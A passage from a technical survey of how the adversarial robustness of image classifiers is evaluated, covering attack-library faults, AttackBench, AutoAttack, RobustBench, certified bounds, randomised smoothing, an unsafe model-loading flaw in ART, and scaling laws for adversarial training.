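The third failure was in the libraries themselves. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in ART, CleverHans, Foolbox and Torchattacks, the four most-used Python attack libraries, returned the last point of the search even if an earlier point had succeeded. This rarely matters on a smooth loss, but the loss of k-winners-take-all, the defence that passes on only the largest outputs of each layer, is jagged. There, PGD had found and discarded an adversarial example for 23% of the images. Keeping those examples would by itself have lowered measured robust accuracy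 from 67% to about 44%.

They then re-tested seven defences on 100 images each and compared their repairs with APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. They ran APGD with two different losses.

| Defence | Original attack | APGD, cross-entropy loss | APGD, logit-ratio loss | After repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
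| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble of diverse networks | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Detector from a 2019 defence | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection, a detector | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

Neither version of APGD was reliable alone. Distillation appeared almost perfect against one loss and useless against the other, and the results were reversed for the 2019 detector. For JPEG compression, APGD had to attack the network without the compression step and rely on the examples transferring, which the checks flagged as a wrong target.

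Pintor and her co-authors chose these defences because most had known evaluation errors, so the table doesn't show how often the checks would find an unknown one. The checks flagged no problems in two sound evaluations, one of a standard model and one of an adversarially trained model. The repairs also needed human judgement. For k-winners-take-all, the repairs left 9% robust accuracy, whereas Tramèr and colleagues had reduced it to nearly zero by using ten times as many samples for each gradient estimate. Two checks were still failing at 9%, correctly indicating that a better attack existed.

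The stuck-search check is harder to interpret. Pintor and colleagues tried ten images on each of the six more recent robust classifiers they examined, and the check fired on between two and ten images for every classifier. They called all six evaluations unreliable, but they did not go on to find stronger attacks within the budget, so the published robust accuracies may still be about right.

### The same attack in different libraries

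The result of even a correctly configured test depends on which implementation of the attack is used. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, from six libraries and from the attacks' inventors. It limited each implementation to 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. It also kept the best example found during each run, so the last-point fault could not affect the scores.

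The score, called optimality, covers every budget at once. For each attack, Cinà and colleagues plotted robust accuracy against ε and measured the area A under the curve. A strong attack pushes the curve down quickly and leaves a small area. They also built a best-known curve from the smallest change that any attack had found for each image, with area A*. If the model's clean accuracy is ρ, and the best-known curve reaches zero at ε₀, then

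optimality = (ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*)

For a model with 90% clean accuracy and ε₀ = 10, ρε₀ is 9. If the best-known curve has an area of 3 and some attack's curve has an area of 5, that attack scores (9 − 5)/(9 − 3), or 67%. An attack that always finds the smallest known change scores 100%.

On CIFAR-10 with the L1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes, the original APGD code scored 90.9% and ART's version scored 26%. Cinà and colleagues traced the gap to ART's default of restarting the attack five times, whereas the original ran it once. AttackBench runs APGD at one ε after another to find the smallest successful change, and the five restarts used up the 2,000 passes before the search reached small values of ε.

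That makes the 26% easy to misread. Restarts normally help, and a tester who runs ART's APGD at a single ε, with enough computation for all five restarts, would avoid this problem. ART's ordinary L∞ PGD also did well. On three defended CIFAR-10 networks, it scored 95.0%, 85.3% and 86.6%, compared with 93.4%, 96.5% and 76.0% for Foolbox's version.

An attack's original implementation is not always the best choice either. On ImageNet with the L∞ norm, the original APGD, which used the cross-entropy loss, scored 39.1%, while the version in the AdvLib library, which used the logit-ratio loss by default, scored 97%.

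AttackBench's detailed tables contain the most worrying result. Against an undefended CIFAR-10 network, Torchattacks' L2 version of APGD made one forward pass per image and no backward pass, so it never computed a gradient. It still recorded success on 5.2% of the images, presumably those the network already misclassified. Torchattacks' L∞ version also computed no gradients when given images in batches, yet it matched the best attacks, at about 98.5%, when given them one at a time. A developer who ran the L∞ version in batches and looked only at robust accuracy would have mistaken this undefended network for a robust one.

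Other faults were easier to notice because they stopped the program. One Foolbox attack crashed while projecting its changes back into the perturbation budget, and one in Torchattacks crashed on certain label numbers. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) advise testers to audit attack code before relying on it. An easy first audit is to run the attack on an undefended model with a large perturbation budget, which should reduce robust accuracy to nearly zero.

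### Toolkits for other purposes

Most other toolkits released after 2018 serve a narrower group of users. *DeepRobust* (2020) and *advertorch v0.1* (Ding, Wang and Jin, 2019) present PyTorch libraries for researchers who study attacks and defences. *AdvSecureNet* (2024) describes a toolkit that can run from the command line and spread work over several graphics cards.

Attacks on malware detectors need their own tools because the altered program still has to run. *secml-malware* (2021) provides gradient-based and gradient-free attacks on Windows malware classifiers. Its family of tools began with *secml* (2019), a general library for testing and explaining models. Pintor and colleagues used *secml* for their experiments. The family also includes SecML-Torch, a newer library for PyTorch models.

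Text also needs different attacks, because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount the way a pixel can. TextAttack swaps words or characters in ways meant to preserve the meaning. Microsoft's Counterfit is a command-line tool that lets security testers run attacks from existing libraries without writing attack code.

Two tools connected with US defence programmes build on ART. Armory, written for a DARPA research programme, packages whole evaluations so that other teams can repeat them. HEART extends ART for teams that test AI systems for the Department of Defense.

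### An unsafe model loader

A robustness test often begins with a model file from someone else, which can be dangerous to open. In May 2026, security databases published CVE-2026-31229, a flaw in the part of ART that runs robustness evaluations on Kubeflow, a system for machine-learning pipelines. The flaw affects every ART version up to and including 1.20.1.

According to Debian's *CVE-2026-31229*, the component opens model files with PyTorch's `torch.load()` but does not set `weights_only=True`. Without that restriction, PyTorch can read the file with pickle, a Python format that can contain instructions as well as data. An attacker needs either to place a malicious file in the storage the pipeline reads from or to control the `model_id` parameter and point it at such a file. When the pipeline loads the file, it runs the attacker's code.

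Averlon's *CVE-2026-31229* rates the flaw's severity 9.8 out of 10. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-31229* (2026), in an assessment dated 13 May 2026, listed no public reports of exploitation and no fix from the maintainers. It recommended upgrading to a release that sets `weights_only=True`, but the newest release a month later was still 1.20.1, which has the flaw. ART's code last changed in December 2025, five months before the flaw became public, according to a June 2026 copy of OpenTrain's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*.

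Teams that use the Kubeflow component can add the missing setting themselves and limit who may write to the model storage or choose the `model_id`. The PGD test above does not use that component, but it assumes that `model` is already in memory. A tester who loads the model from an untrusted file without the same setting runs the same risk.

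## AutoAttack, RobustBench and certified bounds, 2019–2026

Testers who use a library such as ART must choose an attack's step size, loss and number of steps, and a poor choice inflates robust accuracy. Croce and Hein (2020) removed these choices in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, which introduced AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that run with the same settings on every model. They had found that even papers that tried to follow the 2019 evaluation checklist could overestimate robustness, and they blamed the need to tune attacks for each defence.

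### A step size that adjusts itself

PGD takes steps of a fixed size. Large steps jump over peaks in the loss, while small ones may only climb the nearest peak. Croce and Hein also found that the loss usually levels off after a few steps, so running 1,000 steps instead of 100 may gain almost nothing.

Their replacement, Auto-PGD (APGD), needs only the number of steps. With 100 steps it works as follows:

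1. Start with a step of 2ε, the full width of the budget. Each move combines three-quarters of the new step with a quarter of the previous move.
2. Check progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.
3. Halve the step if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss. Also halve it if the best loss has not improved since the last check and the step size did not change then.
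4. After halving, go back to the best point found so far.

At the first check, for example, APGD keeps its step size only if the loss rose in at least 17 of the 22 steps. With ε = 8/255, the initial step of 16/255 can move a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other, and four halvings reduce it to 1/255. The attack therefore searches the whole allowed range early and refines its best result later.

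Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 networks. With cross-entropy as the loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks. It lost mainly on networks with masked gradients, where a very large fixed step worked best.

### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

Cross-entropy itself was a second source of failure. With z for the logits, p for the probabilities and y for the correct label, its gradient is

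(p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ, summed over the other labels i

If p_y rounds to 1, every coefficient is zero, as happened with defensive distillation. Croce and Hein found the same problem in a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. Almost every entry of its gradient was zero until Croce and Hein divided the logits by a constant.

They proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss, which needs no such repair:

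DLR = −(z_y − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

Suppose the logits are 5, 3 and 1, and the first label is correct. The loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying every logit by 100 still gives −200/400 = −0.5, and adding a constant to every logit also leaves the loss unchanged. The denominator uses the third-highest logit because using the second-highest would make the loss exactly −1 for every correctly classified image, so the gradient would be zero.

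The Carlini–Wagner objective has the same numerator as DLR but no denominator, so it still grows with the logits. On individual networks, measured robust accuracy was up to 21 points higher with Carlini–Wagner than with DLR, and never more than 5 points lower.

On average across the 43 networks, the most successful version of PGD left 54.8% robust accuracy with cross-entropy and 50.5% with DLR. APGD left 54.0% and 48.5%, respectively. Changing the loss reduced robust accuracy more than adapting the step size did.

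### Combining four attacks

AutoAttack runs its attacks one after another, and each works only on the images that the earlier ones failed to defeat:

- APGD with cross-entropy makes one run of 100 steps.
- APGD with a targeted form of DLR aims in turn at the nine wrong labels with the highest scores. On CIFAR-10 that means every wrong label. Targeting can matter a great deal: one network kept 48.4% robust accuracy against the untargeted version and 35.9% against the targeted one.
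- FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the label, treating the decision boundary near the image as flat. It also tries nine targets.
- Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that help. It sees only the model's scores and may query the model 5,000 times per image.

Square Attack is useful in a white-box test, even though it ignores most of what the attacker knows, because it never computes gradients and so masked gradients don't affect it.

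An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it, the rule that Carlini and colleagues had recommended in 2019. Take five images that the model classifies correctly before any attack:

| Image | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | Robust? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | fails | fails | fails | fails | yes |
| B | succeeds | succeeds | fails | fails | no |
| C | fails | succeeds | succeeds | fails | no |
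| D | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds | no |
| E | succeeds | fails | fails | succeeds | no |

Each of the four attacks alone leaves three of the five images correctly classified, so the accuracy under each attack is 60%, and so is the average. Together, the attacks leave only image A correctly classified, so robust accuracy is at most 20%.

### Re-testing more than 50 defended models

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 recent papers. For all but one of the 49 deterministic models, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. For the remaining model, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the figure its developers had obtained with 180 restarts of PGD.

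These five CIFAR-10 networks, listed by developer, illustrate how differently the four attacks can perform. The figures are robust accuracies in per cent.

| Network | Reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 47.0 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 43.2 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 |
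| Pang and colleagues | 31.4 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 |
| Chan and colleagues | 15.5 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 58.1 | 71.4 | 0.3 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 52.4 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 |

On Mądry's network, the three gradient attacks gave results within half a point of each other, and Square Attack was much weaker. Square Attack outperformed all three on Xiao's network, which uses k-winners-take-all, because the jagged loss makes the gradients misleading. APGD with DLR was the most dependable attack, never more than 12 points behind the best of the four, while APGD with cross-entropy was once 89 points behind.

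Several networks from the early years of adversarial training also lost a few points, though far fewer than the defences that collapsed. Free training fell from 46.2% to 41.5%, and fast training from 46.1% to 43.2%. TRADES fell from 56.4% to 53.1%, about level with the 53.4% for the early-stopped PGD training of Rice and colleagues.

Croce and Hein also ran nine tests on models that behave randomly. For these, they averaged 20 gradients at each step of APGD and dropped FAB, because it stops so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness can restore the correct classification. Robust accuracy fell below the reported figure in all nine tests, by more than 10 points in seven. They presented AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

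### RobustBench

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard built around AutoAttack. The leaderboard assumes a white-box attacker whose perturbations are limited to 8/255 in the L∞ norm or 0.5 in the L2 norm for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and to 4/255 in the L∞ norm for ImageNet. Separate rankings cover common corruptions such as fog, which involve no attacker, and average scores over corruption types and severities.

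RobustBench excludes models whose gradients are zero, models that make random choices, and models that run an optimisation loop before classifying. These restrictions roughly match the three kinds of obfuscated gradients. No standard attack works reliably on such models, so the organisers exclude them to keep the scores trustworthy, though they accept that this may bias the leaderboard. Diffusion purifiers are excluded because they are random.

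Developers must also publish a paper and share the trained network with the organisers, who run AutoAttack themselves. A developer who submits only AutoAttack results can get a temporary entry marked as unverified. Each entry shows its AutoAttack score beside the best known robust accuracy, which is lower if anyone has found a stronger attack.

The software prints a warning when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished, because such a drop suggests that the gradients may be masked. The organisers added this rule after re-examining the k-winners-take-all network, whose robust accuracy fell from 18.5% to 7.4% when they ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one.

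The Ecosyste.ms page for *robustbench* reproduces the project's CIFAR-10 ranking for the L∞ norm. According to Ecosyste.ms, the repository last changed on 31 March 2025, so newer networks may be missing. The last three rows show earlier networks for comparison.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024, larger network | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| MeanSparse, 2024 | 93.6% | 73.1% |
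| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024, smaller network | 93.1% | 71.6% |
| Peng and colleagues, 2023 | 93.3% | 71.1% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021 | 92.2% | 66.6% |
| Carmon and colleagues, 2019 | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.1% | 44.0% |

Progress has been steady on a consistent test, but the leading network still misclassifies more than a quarter of the test images when an attacker may change each pixel by up to 8/255. It leads second place by 0.6 points, or 61 of the 10,000 images.

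*VanillaBench* (2026) calls RobustBench the most widely used standardised benchmark of its kind, but points out that RobustBench lacks baselines from standard training. The ranking therefore doesn't show how much clean accuracy a network lost in exchange for robustness.

Most of the evidence also comes from very small images. When the organisers described the leaderboard, 96 of its 127 entries were for CIFAR-10, whose images measure 32 by 32 pixels, and only 13 were for ImageNet. Six of the ImageNet entries dealt with adversarial attacks and the other seven with corruptions.

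### Beyond one norm and one budget

A network that resists small L∞ changes may perform poorly under other kinds of change. RobustBench's tutorial tests four networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy simulated fog. The standard network classifies 74.4% of them correctly, while the three adversarially trained networks classify 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% correctly. Adversarial training still improves accuracy on average across all the corruption types.

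*MultiRobustBench* (2023) tested 16 defended models against nine types of attack, including norm-bounded changes, spatial transformations and colour changes. Each type came in 20 strengths, making 180 attacks. Defences had improved average robustness across these attacks, but every model did worse than random guessing against the worst-case attack.

A classifier can do worse than guessing because the attacker studies it before choosing the input, while a guess doesn't depend on the input. The worst-case figure is severe because a single attack type can lower it sharply, and it depends on how strong the strongest attacks are. It is still the relevant figure if an attacker is free to choose among all 180 attacks, whereas the average describes an attacker who picks one at random.

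Talluri, an independent developer testing his own tool, AUTO-ART, reports a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness on leading CIFAR-10 models. This result needs confirmation. He also reports that a screening score about 30 times faster to compute ranks models much as AutoAttack does, with a Kendall correlation of at least 0.81. Without ties, a correlation of 0.81 means the two rankings agree on about nine out of ten pairs of models. The study that introduced the score validated it only on convolutional networks.

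The ranking of networks can depend on the size of the perturbation budget as well as the norm. Suppose network A has 60% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 and 20% at 16/255, while network B has 55% and 30%. A leaderboard fixed at 8/255 ranks A first, although B is the better choice against an attacker who can make changes of up to 16/255.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) report in *Adversarial Frontiers* that such reversals are common. When they varied ε under the L2 norm, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in AutoAttack's ranking. On ImageNet, all ten models moved by at least two places under the L∞ norm. They also note that RobustBench has no ranking for the L0 and L1 norms, which suit attackers who make large changes to a few pixels.

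They recommend minimum-change attacks like those in Foolbox, which estimate robust accuracy at every budget. A tester can combine these attacks by keeping the smallest change any of them found for each image.

Running every available attack would take too much computation, so Scionis and colleagues built ensembles with a limited number of forward and backward passes. They scored candidates with AttackBench's optimality measure. Their procedure starts with an empty ensemble and repeatedly gives more passes to whichever attack adds the most optimality per extra pass. For example, it would choose an attack that adds 0.03 for 300 passes before one that adds 0.05 for 1,000.

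They tested the ensembles on 13 defences that were not used to build them. Under the L2 norm, the ensemble used 4,000 passes per image, compared with up to 7,566 for AutoAttack, and equalled or beat it on 12 of the 13 defences. Under the L1 norm, it did so on eight defences with 4,000 passes and on all 13 with 12,000. Under L∞, the norm of RobustBench's main ranking, the count reached ten, and AutoAttack did better on the other three.

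One way to rank defences without choosing an arbitrary perturbation budget ε is to find the highest robust accuracy that any tested model achieves at each budget, then measure how far a given model falls short of it over the whole range. However, adding a new model can change the scores of the old ones, and a developer who knows which budget matters learns more from the robust accuracy at that budget than from a summary of the whole range.

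### Fitting a defence to a fixed attack

AutoAttack runs four attacks that developers know in advance. A developer can keep adjusting a defence until all four attacks fail, perhaps without meaning to, and a high score is then weak evidence that the defence can withstand other attacks. The RobustBench organisers anticipated this and invited outsiders to submit adaptive attacks.

For ordinary adversarially trained networks, outside attacks have barely lowered accuracy below AutoAttack's figure. The top three CIFAR-10 entries in 2021 scored 66.58%, 65.88% and 64.64% under AutoAttack, and a further attack by their developers lowered these figures by at most 0.06 points. On Mądry's network, the best attack on the leaderboard beat the second-best by 0.03 points. By contrast, the k-winners-take-all network lost another 11 points when the organisers merely restarted Square Attack. AutoAttack's score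 is therefore much more reliable for familiar networks than for those with unusual components.

The reassuring figures only compare known attacks with one another. Talluri cites Guo and colleagues, who studied networks where one part of the loss has a much larger gradient than the rest and pulls the attack in a poor direction. Their attack separates the parts and outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

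*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) replaces AutoAttack's hand-picked combination with one that an automatic search builds from the same attacks. The ensemble is still fixed once the search ends, so developers could fit a defence to it too. RobustBench's column for the best known robust accuracy addresses this problem more directly, as long as people keep attacking the entries.

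### Proofs as lower bounds

Every figure on the leaderboard is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Certified accuracy is a lower bound. It is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly and for which a proof shows that no change within the budget would alter the classification.

A verifier, a program that looks for such proofs, can track the range of every value in the network. Suppose one input value lies between 0.4 and 0.6, another lies between 0.1 and 0.3, and a unit computes twice the first minus the second. The unit's output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The verifier repeats this through every layer. If the correct label's lowest possible score exceeds every other label's highest, it has proved the image robust.

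The ranges tend to become too wide because this simple method does not track how values depend on each other. If a value between 0 and 1 is subtracted from itself, the method gives a range from −1 to 1, although the answer is always 0. Errors like this accumulate, and the proof may fail even for an image on which no attack could fool the network. Croce and colleagues left certified bounds out of their ranking because these bounds often understate robustness considerably, especially for networks not trained for certification.

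Certified lower bounds and attack-based upper bounds on robust accuracy can nevertheless be close. An MNIST network that Zhang and colleagues published in 2020 and trained for certification has a verified robust accuracy of 93.32% at ε = 0.3. Croce and Hein report that AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%. The true robust accuracy must lie between these two figures, so at most 64 of the 10,000 test images remain undecided. The developers' own attack had reduced accuracy only to 96.38%, more than two points above AutoAttack's result.

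The comparison also checks the verifier. If an attack had reduced robust accuracy to 93%, below the supposedly proven minimum, either the proof or the code would have been wrong. According to Talluri, SoundnessBench, a test for verifiers by He and colleagues, revealed bugs in three established ones. Testers should attack certified images too, because a bug in the verifier can make a certificate wrong.

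### Randomised smoothing

Tracking ranges through a large network is difficult. Randomised smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues established for the L2 norm in 2019, uses only the network's outputs. The developer makes many copies of the input, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value of each copy, and returns the label that the classifier gives most often.

Let p be the probability that a noisy copy receives the winning label. If p is above one half, no change with an L2 size below

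R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28.

The formula for R comes from the worst case. An attacker who moves the image by δ also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. For a given p, this lowers the winning label's probability most when that label occupies everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. The probability then falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than R.

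With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. A change of size 0.5, RobustBench's L2 budget, would leave the winning label with a probability of at least 61%. The L∞ budget of 8/255 is much harder to certify, because a change to every value of a CIFAR-10 image can have an L2 size of 1.74. A radius that large would require p to be about 0.99975.

More noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but it also makes the image harder to recognise, which lowers p and clean accuracy. With σ = 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation of half a pixel's full range.

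The developer cannot know p exactly and has to estimate a safe lower limit by sampling. If all n noisy copies get the same label, p is at least 0.001^(1/n) with 99.9% confidence. For σ = 0.5 that gives:

| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Lower limit for p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 99.31% | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 99.931% | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 99.9931% | 1.91 |

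Each copy requires a full pass through the network, while an ordinary prediction requires only one pass. Covering the L∞ budget would take about 27,000 passes for a single small image, even if every copy received the same label. A system that has to answer quickly could use fewer copies and accept a smaller radius, or return the most frequent label without a certificate.

RobustBench bans random models, which keeps smoothed classifiers out of its ranking, although its documentation exempts defences with provable guarantees from the criticism that they only make gradient attacks harder. Croce and Hein judged in 2020 that provable defences, including smoothing, could not yet compete with adversarial training on datasets such as CIFAR-10 when the perturbation budget was large. They compared proven minimums for the provable defences with results under attack for adversarial training. Results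 under attack can overstate robustness but not understate it, so the real difference may have been smaller than the published figures suggested.

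## What adversarial training gained and what it cost, 2019–2026

On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard for L∞ changes of up to 8/255, robust accuracy rose from 44.0% for Mądry's 2017 network to 73.7% in 2024, mostly because networks were larger and trained on more images. The training method changed much less. Training the leading network still involves running PGD at every update and minimising the TRADES loss.

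| Network | Extra training images | Architecture | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | None | Wide residual network | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| Carmon and colleagues, 2019 | 500,000 photographs | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | Photographs | WideResNet-70-16 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 50 million synthetic | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.3% | 70.7% |
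| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 300 million synthetic | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.7% | 73.7% |

In an architecture's name, the first number is its depth in layers and the second is a multiplier for the width of each layer.

A ranking by AutoAttack alone would put a different network first. MeanSparse adds a step to an adversarially trained network to suppress small variations in its internal features. With this step, the 2024 network scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, with 93.60% clean accuracy. But RobustBench records that APGD combined with BPDA cut the score to 73.10%, slightly below the 73.71% of the same network without the step. RobustBench shows the same pattern on CIFAR-100, where MeanSparse scored 44.78% under AutoAttack and 42.25% under APGD with BPDA, compared with 42.66% for the unmodified network. The step probably masks gradients, and it produced no measurable gain in robustness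 in either case.

No newer network seems to have surpassed the 2024 network. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks designed to be certifiable, still lists that network's 74% as the best robust accuracy.

### Photographs without labels, then generated images

People selected and labelled CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images from a much larger collection called 80 Million Tiny Images. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carmon and colleagues used a trained classifier's scores to choose 500,000 more images from that collection, 50,000 for each class, labelled them with a classifier, and ran adversarial training on the combined set. The extra images improved robustness only when used with adversarial training; standard training on them raised clean accuracy by 0.4% but gave no robustness. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) drew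 on the same collection, and both papers improved on the best robust accuracy of the time. Rough labels may be good enough because the stability term in a loss like TRADES doesn't use labels.

Useful photographs soon ran short. Images further down the classifier's ranking are less likely to show any of the ten classes, so adding more of them eventually stops helping. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal et al., 2020) reports that increasing the number of extra images from 200,000 to 500,000 added 1.83 points of robust accuracy. The choice of images also mattered, as a new selection of 500,000 beat Carmon's by 0.71 points with the same training.

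Generative models removed the limit on the number of training images, because a developer can train one on the dataset and then sample as many new images as the budget allows. *Initial Query*, a page that reproduces an older RobustBench table, lists a WideResNet-34-10 with 60.3% robust accuracy after training with 10 million synthetic images, slightly above Carmon's result with photographs. Generated images probably help partly by preventing robust overfitting, since a network trained on each image only once or a few times is unlikely to memorise it.

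The CIFAR-100 ranking shows roughly how much extra data and network size each contribute to robust accuracy. WideResNet-70-16 reached 30.0% without extra images, 34.6% with a million synthetic images and 42.7% with 50 million. These results come from three papers with different training recipes, so the gains are not due to the images alone. The effect of size is easier to isolate because Wang and colleagues trained both WideResNet-70-16 and the smaller WideResNet-28-10 with 50 million synthetic images. The smaller network reached 38.8%, almost four points less than the larger one.

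*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses a diffusion model's internal representations as an additional training signal, alongside the images it generates. For a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, this raised both clean accuracy, from 92.4% to 93.2%, and robust accuracy, from 67.3% to 67.9%, though the result is far from the record.

*Lipschitz Thinking* reports that generated images also improve certified networks, raising certified accuracy by up to 8 points. The survey cites Prach and Lampert's finding that each doubling of the training set adds about 5% on CIFAR-10, so each further gain of the same size requires more new data than the last.

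### A scaling law for robust accuracy

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues asked how far this approach could go. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, from generators with Fréchet inception distances (FID) of 1.65 to 35.54. FID compares the statistics of generated and real images, and a lower value means a better generator.

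They then fitted a formula to the test loss. With N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training images, it is

L = A/N^α + B′/D^γ + E′

B′ = B(1 + FID)^s and E′ = E(1 + FID)^t

A larger network shrinks the first term of L, and more images shrink the second. E′ remains no matter how large the network is or how many images it trains on. Better images lower E′ and make each additional image more useful. According to the fit, E′ is 0.56 for a generator with an FID of 1.76 and 0.48 for a perfect one, so even unlimited perfect data would leave some loss. The formula also predicted the losses on two datasets that Bartoldson and colleagues had left out of the fit, but it fitted poorly for the worst generator.

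Training a network of size N on a dataset of size D takes about 7,822 × N × D floating-point operations (FLOPs), compared with about 6 × N × D for an ordinary language model. The extra compute comes partly from the attack inside the training loop and partly from convolutional layers, which apply the same parameters at many positions in an image. Bartoldson and colleagues minimised L for a fixed amount of compute and found that the best N grows as compute to the power 0.48 and the best D as compute to the power 0.52. With 100 times more compute, the network should therefore be about 9 times larger and the dataset about 11 times larger.

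By this standard, the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. It reached 70.7% robust accuracy, while a network with 79 million parameters, trained with the same compute on more images, reached 71.6%. The smaller network also needs less than a third of the computation per prediction, which makes it more practical to run. The law predicts that a developer can halve the best network size and make up for it with about 10% more training compute.

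The record of 73.7% took more than 10²¹ FLOPs. Bartoldson and colleagues extrapolate the law to predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. They estimate that reaching that level would take roughly 10³⁰ FLOPs, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 data-centre GPUs. That is around a billion times the compute used for the record.

The exact figure of 10³⁰ is unreliable because it extends a curve across nine orders of magnitude and assumes that the networks and the training method stay the same. A more efficient method would move the whole curve, as better image generators already have. The slow growth near the record is much better supported, because the fitted runs come close to that range. That slow growth is enough to show that adding compute is a poor way to gain the next ten points.

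### Images that people misread

A plateau at 90% could be a fault in the formula or could mean that some attacked images have no clear correct answer. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong and showed them to three members of their team and to GPT-4. The people labelled about 64% correctly on average, and GPT-4 labelled 44% correctly. Assuming people would get the other 7,371 images right, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%.

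They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. Of the 2,629 images, 727 were invalid. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people agreed on the same wrong label, because the attack had turned the image into a recognisable object of another class. The other invalid images showed nothing clear. Invalid images are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, because their original labels no longer fit. Leaving out all 727 raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.5% and the human estimate to 96.5%.

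The perturbation budget of 8/255 is sometimes large enough to change what a 32-by-32-pixel image shows, although testers had treated it as too small to do so. A network that scored 100% on this test would therefore have to disagree with people on some images.

The close match between the human figure and the predicted plateau is weaker evidence than it looks. The human figure comes from only three colleagues, who misread some of the images even before the attack, so the attack didn't cause all their errors. Nobody checked the assumption about the other 7,371 images. AutoAttack also computed these changes to fool one particular network. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks on robust networks fooled people more often than attacks on ordinary ones, so the share of invalid images may be much lower for weaker networks.

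### The loss of clean accuracy

The leading robust network on CIFAR-10 has a clean accuracy of 93.7%, compared with 99.5% for the best standard model. *VanillaBench* compares the clean accuracy of each of 186 networks in four RobustBench rankings with that of the best standard model on the same dataset and that of a standard model with the same or a similar architecture. The gaps below are averages in percentage points.

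| Ranking | Networks | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to best standard model | Gap to matched architecture | Gap, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The gap to the best model measures what a buyer who could use any model gives up. The matched gap comes closer to measuring the effect of adversarial training itself, because it leaves out the difference between, say, an old convolutional network and a modern one with far more pretraining.

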